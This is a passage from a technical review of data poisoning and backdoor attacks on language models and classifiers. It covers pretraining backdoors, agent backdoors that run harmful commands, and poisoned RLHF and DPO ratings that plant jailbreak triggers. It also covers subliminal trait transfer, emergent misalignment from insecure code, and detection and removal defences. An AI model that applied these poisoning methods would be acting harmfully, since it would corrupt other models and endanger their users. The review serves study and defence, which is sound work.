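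### Why a count can matter more than a share

Souly and colleagues found the near-constant count by experiment and did not derive it from a theory. The following explanation is an inference from the older results on corrupted examples.

In Kearns and Li's two-concept argument, the adversary has to match the number of honest examples at a disputed input. If that input is common, this number grows with the training set, so the attacker needs more poisoned examples. Suppose an attacker wants to change how a model continues a word that occurs in one document in a thousand. If clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones in Souly's experiment, a corpus of 12 billion tokens has about 7,000 clean documents with that word, and 250 poisoned documents make up 3.4% of the documents containing it. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, about 155,000 clean documents contain the word, and the poisoned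 share falls to 0.16%.

A backdoor attacker avoids this competition by using a rare trigger. If no clean document contains the trigger, every document that does is poisoned, in both the small corpus and the large one. Adding clean text therefore teaches the model nothing about what follows the trigger.

This doesn't conflict with the older bounds, which limit only the average error on ordinary inputs, because those inputs almost never include the trigger.

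This explains why the count need not grow, but not why it is 250 rather than 25, or why a billion tokens of clean text between two poisoned documents failed to erase what the model had learned from the first. Part of the answer may be that larger models learn from fewer examples, as Souly and colleagues point out, and that this offsets some of the dilution. In their pretraining runs, the larger models also had larger corpora. The researchers varied the amount of clean text at a fixed model size only for the two smallest models, and only by a factor of four.

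If the explanation is right, a fixed number of poisoned documents should become less effective as the corpus grows whenever they have to outweigh honest text on the same subject. Nightshade's pictures behaved this way, and documents that promote a product or make false medical claims should too, at least for subjects that many honest documents discuss. The attacker might do better with obscure subjects, which have little honest text.

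### Damage to ordinary text

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied poison with no trigger at all. They corrupted a controlled share ε of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text, compared with a matching model trained without poison. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed a power law,

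$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}.$$

For this kind of damage, then, the share does matter, and a fixed number of poisoned documents does less harm in a larger corpus.

The exponent a determines how much the damage falls as the share of poison shrinks. In a simple theory it would be 2. A small share of poison moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to ε, as in the earlier calculation for support vector machines. Near a smooth minimum, the loss on clean text rises with the square of that distance, so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. Halder and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth training problem whose clean solution lies at such a minimum can produce only whole-number exponents. Their language models had fractional exponents, which changed with model size and during training.

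They trace fractional exponents to rare, extreme examples that carry useful information. A learner can protect itself by capping the influence of any one example. Lowering the cap limits the influence of poisoned examples but also discards much of the useful information in the rare ones. The best cap depends on the amount of poison, and the damage that remains at that cap scales as a fractional power of ε.

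Halder and colleagues derived the exponent exactly for a form of linear regression in which q describes how quickly extreme examples become rare. If the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of parameters, the exponent is q/(q + 2). If examples are plentiful, it is 2 − 2/q. For q = 4, these are 2/3 and 3/2, so a tenth of the poison does about a fifth of the damage in the first case and a thirtieth in the second. The result suggests that a learner with too little data for its size gains much less from removing some of the poison than one with plentiful data. Halder and colleagues offer numerical evidence, but no proof, for the hypothesis that this applies to language models.

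### Behaviours harder than gibberish

The AI company Anthropic, which ran the 250-document study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, limited its claim to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The backdoors made models produce gibberish, which takes no skill, or switch languages, which they could already do. Developers train leading models on trillions of tokens, so applying the result to them means extrapolating well beyond the tested range.

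Two experiments from 2026 tried to implant more consequential behaviours in agents, which are language models that act by running commands and using other software. In *SilentCall* (2026), the attacker fine-tunes a model with 4 billion parameters to make hidden calls to a software tool when it sees the trigger. Across 161 training runs, success was again predicted by the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But the attack needed many more poisoned examples than in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. No run with fewer than 750 reached a 90% success rate, even when poison made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, whereas Souly and colleagues covered a hundredfold range, so this is a narrower test of whether the number needed stays constant.

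In these runs, clean examples served instead to keep the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models that had learned the backdoor showed the behaviour on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. An attacker therefore has to supply enough poison to install the behaviour, but not so much that it also appears without the trigger.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied backdoors planted in the pretraining data of models that later become agents. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into command-line agents through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on clean data. The backdoor is meant to make the agent run a harmful command on the user's computer when it reads a trigger. One trigger is a rare string that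 the attacker must later get the agent to read. The other is ordinary text that users at the targeted organisation are likely to type, so the attacker does not need to plant anything after training.

The table shows success rates after all post-training, with 0.1% of the corpus poisoned. Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success if it produced the command at least once, because a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times. The rates for a single attempt are much lower.

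| Trigger | Parameters | At least once in 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Larger models were more vulnerable, although their corpus held the same amount of poison. Each figure is an average over three training runs, which differed widely. For ordinary text and 1.7 billion parameters, the rates over 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

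The style of the poisoned documents mattered at least as much as their quantity, so neither a count nor a share fully describes an attack. At the same 0.1% share, the agent with 4 billion parameters produced the command for 92.7% of prompts with one style of document and 3.2% with another.

Hu and colleagues also lowered the share of poison for the rare-string trigger in the largest model, with one training run at each level. The success rate over 32 attempts fell from 20.0% at a share of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%, a slight rise they attribute to chance. That lowest share was 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. Souly and colleagues reliably produced gibberish with about that much poison, but here it gave an attacker only occasional control over an agent. Since the corpus always had 100 billion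 tokens, these runs do not show whether the number of poisoned documents needed for this harder behaviour stays constant as the corpus grows.

### What survives post-training

When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, clean post-training did almost nothing to remove the agent's backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the ordinary-text trigger had a success rate of 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate had averaged only 30.2% before post-training, because the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format in which an agent receives its tasks. A developer who tested for backdoors before post-training could have underestimated the problem.

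Hu and colleagues also say that the backdoors of Souly and colleagues survived post-training, but the original experiments do not support this. Souly and colleagues did not test their gibberish backdoors against realistic post-training. They tested the language-switching backdoor against simulated safety training, which taught the model to answer German questions in English. This training cut the backdoor's success rate to almost zero in Pythia. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had acquired the backdoor in fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut the rate to below 30%.

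These outcomes may differ because post-training removes a behaviour most reliably when it trains directly against it. The simulated safety training penalised German answers, which were what the backdoor produced. Ordinary safety training similarly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and in Zhang's experiments it removed the jailbreaking attack but not the attacks that caused gibberish, leaked prompts or product preferences. A normal post-training set would contain few examples that correct those behaviours. Hu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their agent, which learned to use its tools from clean examples that never contradicted what the poisoned data had taught it about the trigger.

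Training on clean data can also weaken a backdoor, even when that is not its purpose. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning on harmless data substantially reduced the success of backdoors in software-engineering agents. Subsequent reinforcement learning could preserve the remaining backdoor behavior, and in some settings strengthened it.

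The paper links a backdoor's survival through fine-tuning to its initial strength and to how well its gradient agrees with the gradient of the clean data. As in gradient matching, training on clean data reinforces the backdoor if the two gradients point in similar directions and helps erase it if they point in opposite directions. This holds only for small steps and does not predict the whole course of training or the effects of reinforcement learning. An attacker can still exploit it, and the paper's proposed method for strengthening backdoors in advance raised their success rate after post-training. It is not known whether longer post-training or different data would remove such backdoors completely.

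## Poisoning instructions, preferences and model-written data, 2023 to 2026

The post-training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant uses much smaller datasets, which come from different suppliers.

Instruction tuning trains a model on instructions paired with good responses. According to *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), developers combine existing datasets, have other language models write the pairs, or curate them by hand. Outsiders can contribute to some of these collections directly. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) notes that OpenAI's InstructGPT was trained on prompts that users had submitted, and that the academic project Super-NaturalInstructions encourages anyone to add data. Preference training then uses people's or other models' ratings of which of two responses is better. Developers can also collect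 upvotes and downvotes from ordinary users.

These datasets are small enough for one supplier to contribute a noticeable share. Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, has 52,000 examples, so 250 poisoned examples, which were enough to plant backdoors during pretraining, would make up about 0.5% of it.

### Poison that spreads to unseen tasks

Instruction tuning is meant to train a model on some tasks so that it can also do others. Wan and colleagues tested whether the effects of poisoned examples also carry over to other tasks. Their attacker can add a few hundred training examples but has no access to the victim's model, and wants that model to judge any text that mentions a chosen name as positive.

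They trained models on ten datasets for judging sentiment or detecting toxic comments, with about 500 examples each, and poisoned five of them. To test the attack, they inserted the name into negative texts from 13 classification tasks that the models had never seen. With 100 falsely labelled examples, about 2% of the data, a model with 3 billion parameters classified 92.8% of these texts as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs did not suffer. When the poisoned examples were correctly labelled, the rate was 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400. For this clean-label version, the researchers chose positive texts that a model tended to classify as negative, because a surprising label changes a network more than an obvious one.

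A second attack aimed to make the model fail at any task when the name appeared. It worked much better when the poison was spread across many training tasks. When 756 poisoned examples came from two tasks, scores on unseen tasks fell by 10.6 points. When they came from 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points. An unpoisoned model lost 8.1 points on the same test, because inserting a name can make the reference answer wrong.

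### Are larger models easier to poison?

Model size had opposite effects in these two attacks. In the first, the model with 3 billion parameters made the intended error more than twice as often as one with 770 million. In the second, the model with 11 billion parameters lost 25.0 points on average and the one with 770 million lost 36.9.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested whether larger models learn more from poisoned data, using 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned. The poison had one of three aims: compliance with harmful requests, a political bias, or a backdoor that puts security flaws into code. After five passes through the data, larger models had learned significantly more of the harmful compliance and the bias. They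 had also learned more of the backdoor behavior, but that trend was not statistically significant.

The Gemma 2 family showed the reverse pattern, with larger models apparently less susceptible. With Gemma 2 excluded, the trend was significant for all three aims. Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more from each example, or that their safety training may be easier to undo, but tested neither explanation.

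In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried to make three Gemma 3 models favor each of 30 public figures, and the attack worked for more of the figures in larger models. The Gemma 2 exception therefore didn't recur in Gemma 3, at least for this attack.

### From ratings to a reward model to a language model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), ratings influence the language model in two steps:

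1. A reward model learns to predict the ratings. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and its training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. The loss is small if the preferred response scores much higher.

2. The language model writes new responses to a set of prompts and the reward model scores them. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

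Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, considered a malicious rater who also writes the prompts, as raters did for one of Anthropic's datasets. This rater submits harmful requests that contain a trigger and marks the more harmful response as the better one. The rater aims to make the assistant comply with any harmful request that contains the trigger. To simulate the attack, Rando and Tramèr altered some of the 42,537 ratings in that dataset.

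The reward model was easy to corrupt. After training on honest ratings, it scored the safer response higher in 73% of test pairs. Poisoning 0.5% of the ratings, or 212, cut this to 42.5% when the trigger was present and left it at about 74% when the trigger was absent. But the backdoor appeared in the finished language model only when at least 5% of the ratings, or about 2,100, were poisoned. This threshold was the same for models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

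The second step weakens the attack because the attacker has less control over it. In instruction tuning, an attacker can write the response that the model learns to imitate. In this step of RLHF, the attacker contributes only prompts, because the language model writes the responses and the reward model scores them. If the language model never produces a harmful response to a prompt with the trigger, training cannot reinforce that behavior.

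The reward must also be consistent. With 0.5% poison, the reward model still preferred the safer response in more than 40% of the triggered pairs, so the language model got inconsistent rewards. With 5% poison, the reward model preferred the safer response in 28.2% of them. If the developer uses the same prompts in both steps, a larger share of poison also puts more triggered prompts into the second step, where the language model gets more chances to try a harmful response. With fresh prompts, the trigger would not appear in the second step at all. Rando and Tramèr suggest another reason, which is that RLHF has to tolerate false ratings anyway because honest raters often disagree.

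They consider a share of 5% probably impractical for a real attacker. An attacker who cared about only one harmful topic could succeed with 3%. Once the general backdoor took hold, it worked even for requests on topics that the training data had not covered. Supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data did not produce a general backdoor.

### Training directly on the ratings

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. For each comparison, it raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with a strength of

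$$\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big).$$

Here $\hat r$ is an implicit score that increases with how much training has raised a response's probability. If the model already scores the preferred response 3 points higher, the strength is only 0.05, but it rises to 0.95 if an attacker swaps the two labels. Falsifying a rating therefore does the most damage when an honestly trained model would score the preferred response higher by a wide margin.

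Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, compared falsifying ratings at random with falsifying carefully chosen ones, using the ratings that Rando and Tramèr had used. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of the poisoned model's responses from 1 to 5. Falsifying 4% of the ratings at random gave an average score of 3.43. Falsifying a carefully chosen 0.5% gave almost the same average, 3.42, while falsifying a random 0.5% gave 2.26.

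DPO was thus about as hard to poison as RLHF for an attacker who picks ratings at random, though the two teams measured success differently. An attacker who picks the most influential ratings needs far fewer, but first has to train a copy of the model on the clean data. A substitute model may be a poor guide, because different ratings are easy for different models. The most influential 0.5% of ratings for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, and those for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with either.

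Attacks without a trigger needed much more poison, because the false ratings have to outweigh honest ratings of similar requests. Even an attacker who chose the most effective ratings to falsify had to change 25% of the ratings to match the effect of falsifying 50% at random.

The same amount of poisoned data can affect models very differently. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned 3% of the comparisons used to train 22 models with DPO, so that a trigger would make each model mention a particular brand or political subject. Averaged over four such targets, the trigger raised the frequency of mentions by 82 percentage points in one model and by less than 1 point in another. Model size explained little of this variation. In Llama 2, the effect fell from 67 points at 7 billion parameters to 12 at 13 billion, but in Qwen 2.5 it rose from 16 points at 3 billion parameters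 to 78 at 14 billion, then fell to 54 at 32 billion.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) studies an attacker who can influence training only through an ordinary user's upvotes and downvotes. After DPO training on 2,000 comparisons, 10% of them poisoned, the model included the planted content in 5% of its open-ended answers. Its score on a short test of general knowledge did not change significantly. One person would find it hard to supply 10% of all feedback at a company with millions of users.

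### A trait hidden in lists of numbers

Developers often train a "student" model on the output of a "teacher" model. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that the student can pick up a trait of the teacher from data that do not mention it. They called this subliminal learning. In the set-up that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, the teacher is told to be obsessed with, say, cats, and then continues sequences of numbers. The student trains only on these numbers. Afterwards it sometimes names cats as its favourite animal, and may answer in puns about them. Cloud's team found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

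An attacker who controlled the teacher model could use this for a clean-label attack. A list of numbers has no wrong continuation, so a person checking the data would find nothing to object to.

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. If teacher and student start with the same parameters, imitating the teacher moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. Let J describe how the model's outputs on some input respond to small changes in the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a small step of size α to reduce the squared difference, it moves by $\alpha J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap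 between this step and the teacher's change is

$$\big(\alpha J^{\top}J\Delta\big)\cdot\Delta = \alpha\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The overlap cannot be negative, whatever the input. If Δ was a training step that strengthened a preference for cats, then training the student to imitate the teacher on lists of numbers will either strengthen that preference in the student or leave it unchanged. In gradient matching, the attacker had to alter images until their gradients pointed the right way. Here the attacker doesn't need to do this, because the teacher and student share a starting point.

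The calculation doesn't work for a student with different starting parameters, because that student has a different J and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides Δ. The calculation also covers only small steps by a student that imitates the teacher's exact outputs, whereas the students in the experiment took many steps on sampled numbers.

A later study, as reported in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), traced most of the transfer to the few positions in a sequence where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Most of the effect disappeared when researchers excluded those positions from training.

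### Does the student need the same starting model?

Some experiments support the condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animals between an OLMo model and a Qwen model, with each model serving as teacher to the other. Training raised the rate at which students named the teacher's animal by at most 1.3 percentage points. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. A teacher that was very good at counting letters answered unrelated questions, and training on those answers made a student based on the same model better at counting letters. A student based on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training brought it to 80.9%.

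Tang and colleagues nevertheless found transfer without a shared starting model by running far more trials on much smaller models. Most of their tests used versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters that differed in their initial parameters, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They counted how many students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and measured how far those students exceeded their matched controls.

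| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

When both properties differed, 5,010 of about 26,000 students beat every control, and chance would rarely produce more than 586. The transfer is real but usually so weak that a study with a few pairs of models could easily miss it. The strongest cases tended to follow long training that damaged the student's general language ability. Transfer therefore does not strictly require a shared starting model, though sharing one makes a large difference in Pythia. In the OLMo family, models with the same initial parameters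 but different pretraining corpora had no advantage over models that differed in both.

Tang and colleagues also observed the effect when they trained all of a model's parameters. Despite the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, then, the effect is not just a product of LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged.

Transfer between different models was more consistent, occurring in 26 of 30 pairs, when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from sampled numbers. But those probabilities include animal names, even if no animal appears in the text. In a related test, leaving the names out of the comparison greatly reduced the transfer.

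Draganov and colleagues got strong transfer between model families by replacing the numbers with ordinary instruction data. They told their teacher model, Gemma 3, to love a particular subject and to answer Alpaca's questions briefly. They then removed every answer in which a list of patterns or another language model detected the subject. GPT-4.1 models trained on a random nine-tenths of the remaining data named Ronald Reagan in 80% of their answers when asked for a favourite, and the United Kingdom in 50%. Models trained on answers from a neutral Gemma 3 hardly ever did so.

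The calculation with a shared J cannot explain this result. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations between subjects and subtle habits of wording. Some of the answers in the British dataset did use British turns of phrase, and the liking transferred much better through open-ended questions, which leave more room for style, than through narrower ones. If they are right, the data are related to the trait after all.

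All the examples in these main tests came from the biased teacher. When the researchers mixed in clean answers, the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, which is also 40% poisoned. Unlike the 250-document backdoors, this attack has no rare trigger, so every clean answer probably pulls the student back towards a neutral style. Draganov and colleagues also made a version with a trigger, and none of the data filters they tried reliably stopped either version.

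### Insecure code and general misbehaviour

Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that a narrow dataset can change a model's behaviour far outside its subject. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, they fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. This "emergent misalignment" was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

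Two controls helped to narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, so fine-tuning on code was not enough. Models trained on insecure code that was presented as educational did not change either, so the context in which the model gives the flawed code must matter, not just the flaws. One interpretation is that a malicious assistant would give flawed code to an unsuspecting user, and the model learns that general character along with the specific habit.

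This could let a poisoner mount a broad attack with data that look like a narrow quality problem. Code with a security flaw may still do what the user asked, so a reviewer who checks only whether it works would accept it. Draganov and colleagues cite another experiment by Betley's team, in which training on facts about Hitler led a model to adopt his persona. In the insecure-code experiment, however, the flawed code made up the whole fine-tuning dataset, whereas an outside supplier would usually control only a small part of one. The experiment does not show how much flawed code would produce the same change in a mostly clean dataset.

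## Finding and removing poison, 2018 to 2026

A developer can look for poison in the data before training, limit its influence during training, or examine the finished model. Li and colleagues note that most methods for finished models need the model's parameters and a small set of clean examples, but not the training data. This matters to anyone who downloads someone else's model, because they can check only the finished model.

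### Looking for examples that stand out

A small mark changes a photograph far less than ordinary photographs differ from one another, so poisoned images are hard to find from their pixels. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked instead at the features that a trained network computes. A network that has learned a backdoor relies on the trigger to predict the attacker's label, so its features should amplify the trigger. The method has five steps:

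1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. For each class, record the features $R(x_i)$ of every image with that label, and subtract the class average $\hat R$.
3. Find the direction v in which these features vary most.
4. Give each image the score

$$s_i = \big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

5. Remove the images with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

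Poison can determine the direction v because it forms a second cluster within the class. If a share ε of the class is poisoned and the averages of the two clusters are a distance D apart, the poison adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the line between them. Suppose the clean features have a variance of up to 1, depending on the direction. With 10% poison at a distance of 8, the extra variance is 5.8, so v will point roughly along that line. With 1% poison at the same distance, it is only 0.6, and natural variation can hide it. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the clusters if

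$$D^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where σ² is the largest variance of either cluster in any direction. This requires a distance of about 8σ for 10% poison and 24σ for 1%.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 falsely labelled images to a class of 5,000. In the 16 attacks in their main results, between 74% and 99.9% of triggered images got the attacker's label. After removal and retraining, the rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained without poison, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92% to 93%. The method removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 attacks. In the worst case it missed 57 of 250, too few to restore the backdoor.

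The developer has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the algorithm removes 1.5 times that number from every class. For a limit of 500, it removes 7,500 images from the ten classes, of which at least 7,000 are clean.

The method fails if the attacker keeps the poison from standing out. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on correctly labelled poison whose features overlap with those of clean images. The researchers specified which class contained the poison and let the method flag 135 images, although only 100 were poisoned. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned images, and in its best case it found almost half.

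### Cleaning from 22 verified images

A developer who has confirmed a few poisoned examples can search for others like them. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) did this on CIFAR-10 with 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

A classifier trained on 22 images would simply memorise them. SAGE therefore trains a network on a separate dataset to give images of the same class similar features, and then uses it unchanged to compare every training image with the verified ones. If $c_{ij}$ is the similarity between training image i and verified image j, and $g_j$ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, the score of image i is

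$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau c_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau c_{ij}}}.$$

The number τ sets how much more the closest matches count. Suppose τ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned images and 0.5 to all 20 clean ones. Each poisoned image then counts about 55 times as much as each clean one, and the image's score is 0.85. SAGE removes every image that scores at least 0.5.

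Han and colleagues hid 500 poisoned images among the 50,000, using three clean-label targeted attacks. In every setting, SAGE found at least 480 of them on average, and it removed 769–995 images in total. It cut the success rate of gradient matching from 75–100% to at most 5%, and that of bullseye polytope, a refinement of convex polytope, from at least 95% to zero. It was less effective against four clean-label backdoors, lowering their success rates from 90–94% to 13–46%.

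The hardest part of using SAGE may be finding the two poisoned images it starts from. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images of this kind. If 1% of the images are poisoned and an inspector recognises 14% of those, confirming two takes about 1,400 inspections on average. SAGE is more practical after an incident, when investigators already have some poisoned images. Defences that use only clean references need more of them, typically 100 to 10,000, and can fail if even one is secretly poisoned. Han and colleagues did not test how SAGE copes with a mislabelled reference.

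SAGE also relies on the undiscovered poison resembling the confirmed examples. An attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, though this would make them somewhat less effective. The experiments did not test this strategy.

### Dropping examples during training

A developer can watch how each example affects the model during training instead of cleaning the data first. EPIC, a method Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman published in 2022, groups training examples by their gradients and drops isolated ones as training proceeds. An isolated example pushes the model in a direction that few other examples do.

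Han and colleagues compared EPIC with SAGE and with Deep k-NN, which removes an image if its label differs from the labels of most of its neighbours in feature space. The table shows the results against gradient matching on networks trained from scratch, when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 16.

| Defence | Images removed | Poisoned images among them | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
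|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |

EPIC stopped the attack in 19 of 20 trials, but accuracy was 7 points lower than without a defence. Accuracy also fell by almost 5 points with Deep k-NN, which removed less than 0.5% of the images, so most of the drop probably comes from some other difference in how the researchers retrained the networks, rather than from discarding data. EPIC itself seems to lower accuracy by about 2 points more than the other two defences.

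It is also unclear why EPIC worked. It discarded 40% of the training set but caught only 60 poisoned images, whereas discarding 40% at random would have caught about 200. Those 60 may have been the most effective ones, or losing so many clean images may have disrupted the attack. When the network started from pretrained features, EPIC caught far more of the poison, between 374 and 481 images, and accuracy did not fall. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, EPIC discarded 40% of the images and lowered accuracy by almost 6 points without reducing the attack's success rate.

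### Searching for a small trigger

Cleaning the data does not always remove the poison. Draganov and colleagues found in 2026 that their poison survived all eleven data-level defences they tested. They recommend that developers also audit the trained model and examine its internals.

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early method for checking image classifiers for backdoors. It needs the trained network and some correctly labelled images, but not the training data. In a backdoored network, a small mark is enough to move any image into the attacker's class, while moving every image into an ordinary class should take a much larger change.

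Neural Cleanse looks for the short cut by treating each class in turn as the attacker's possible choice. It searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which together change an image x into

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta.$$

The pattern replaces the image's pixels where the mask is 1 and leaves them unchanged where it is 0. For each class, the method searches for the smallest mask that makes the network assign images from all the other classes to that class. A network with 43 classes yields 43 candidate triggers. If one is far smaller than the rest, the method reports a backdoor and identifies that trigger's class as the target.

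This works only if the trigger is small and affects images from every other class, and if only a few classes are infected. An attacker can instead use a larger or more diffuse trigger, or one that works only on images from certain classes. Wang and colleagues adapted their search to handle class-specific triggers. The search may also return a pattern that is smaller than the attacker's or slightly different from it, because it looks for the smallest pattern that activates the backdoor.

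### Repair by further training

The developer can also use a recovered trigger to remove the backdoor, by adding the trigger to clean images, keeping their correct labels and training the network further on them. Honest suppliers almost never provide such examples. Wang and colleagues also tried removing the neurons that respond most to the recovered trigger, and blocking inputs that activate those neurons.

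Repair is less dependable if the developer doesn't know the trigger. One earlier method removed neurons that contribute little to ordinary classifications, in the hope that the backdoor used them. Wang and colleagues found that this method quickly damaged their traffic-sign network's performance. Some backdoors also survive ordinary fine-tuning on clean data.

For language models, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports better results for targeted latent adversarial training, which works without knowing the trigger. This method disturbs the model's internal state to encourage bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway.

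Removing a backdoor by editing the model directly requires finding the parts that produce the backdoor's behaviour, which are not necessarily the parts that recognise the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that make models with 1 and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it. The researchers could compare prompts with and without the triggers because they knew what the triggers were, but a developer facing an unknown backdoor cannot do this.

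### Recovering triggers from language models

Neural Cleanse searches by making small changes to pixels. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so the same kind of search doesn't work directly on text. Trying every possibility is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion three-token sequences.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search for a backdoor's trigger. Language models with backdoors tend to memorise the poison, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce some of its training text, then tests strings that recur in this text as possible triggers. A real trigger causes distinctive patterns in the model's output probabilities and in its attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence the next one. The scanner needs access to the model's internals, but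 according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, its users do not need to know what the backdoor does.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with backdoors that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test, it recovered a working trigger from most of the six models trained to write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass such a test about 5% of the time. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context instead of a fixed string.

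*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) detects backdoors by comparing how fine-tuning changed a suspect model's weights with how it changed those of clean models. This requires clean models and the weights from before and after fine-tuning. The method flagged every backdoored model in the paper, but at first it also flagged two of six clean models that the researchers had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the method still caught every backdoor. It separated backdoored from clean models less clearly on GPT-2 and Qwen than on SmolLM2, the model used to develop it, and the threshold for Qwen was based on one clean model.

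Some methods find the topic of a trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a version of Llama 2 whose trigger is a string about deployment. The method ranked a group of phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the backdoor. An auditor would learn where to look but would not have proof that a backdoor exists.

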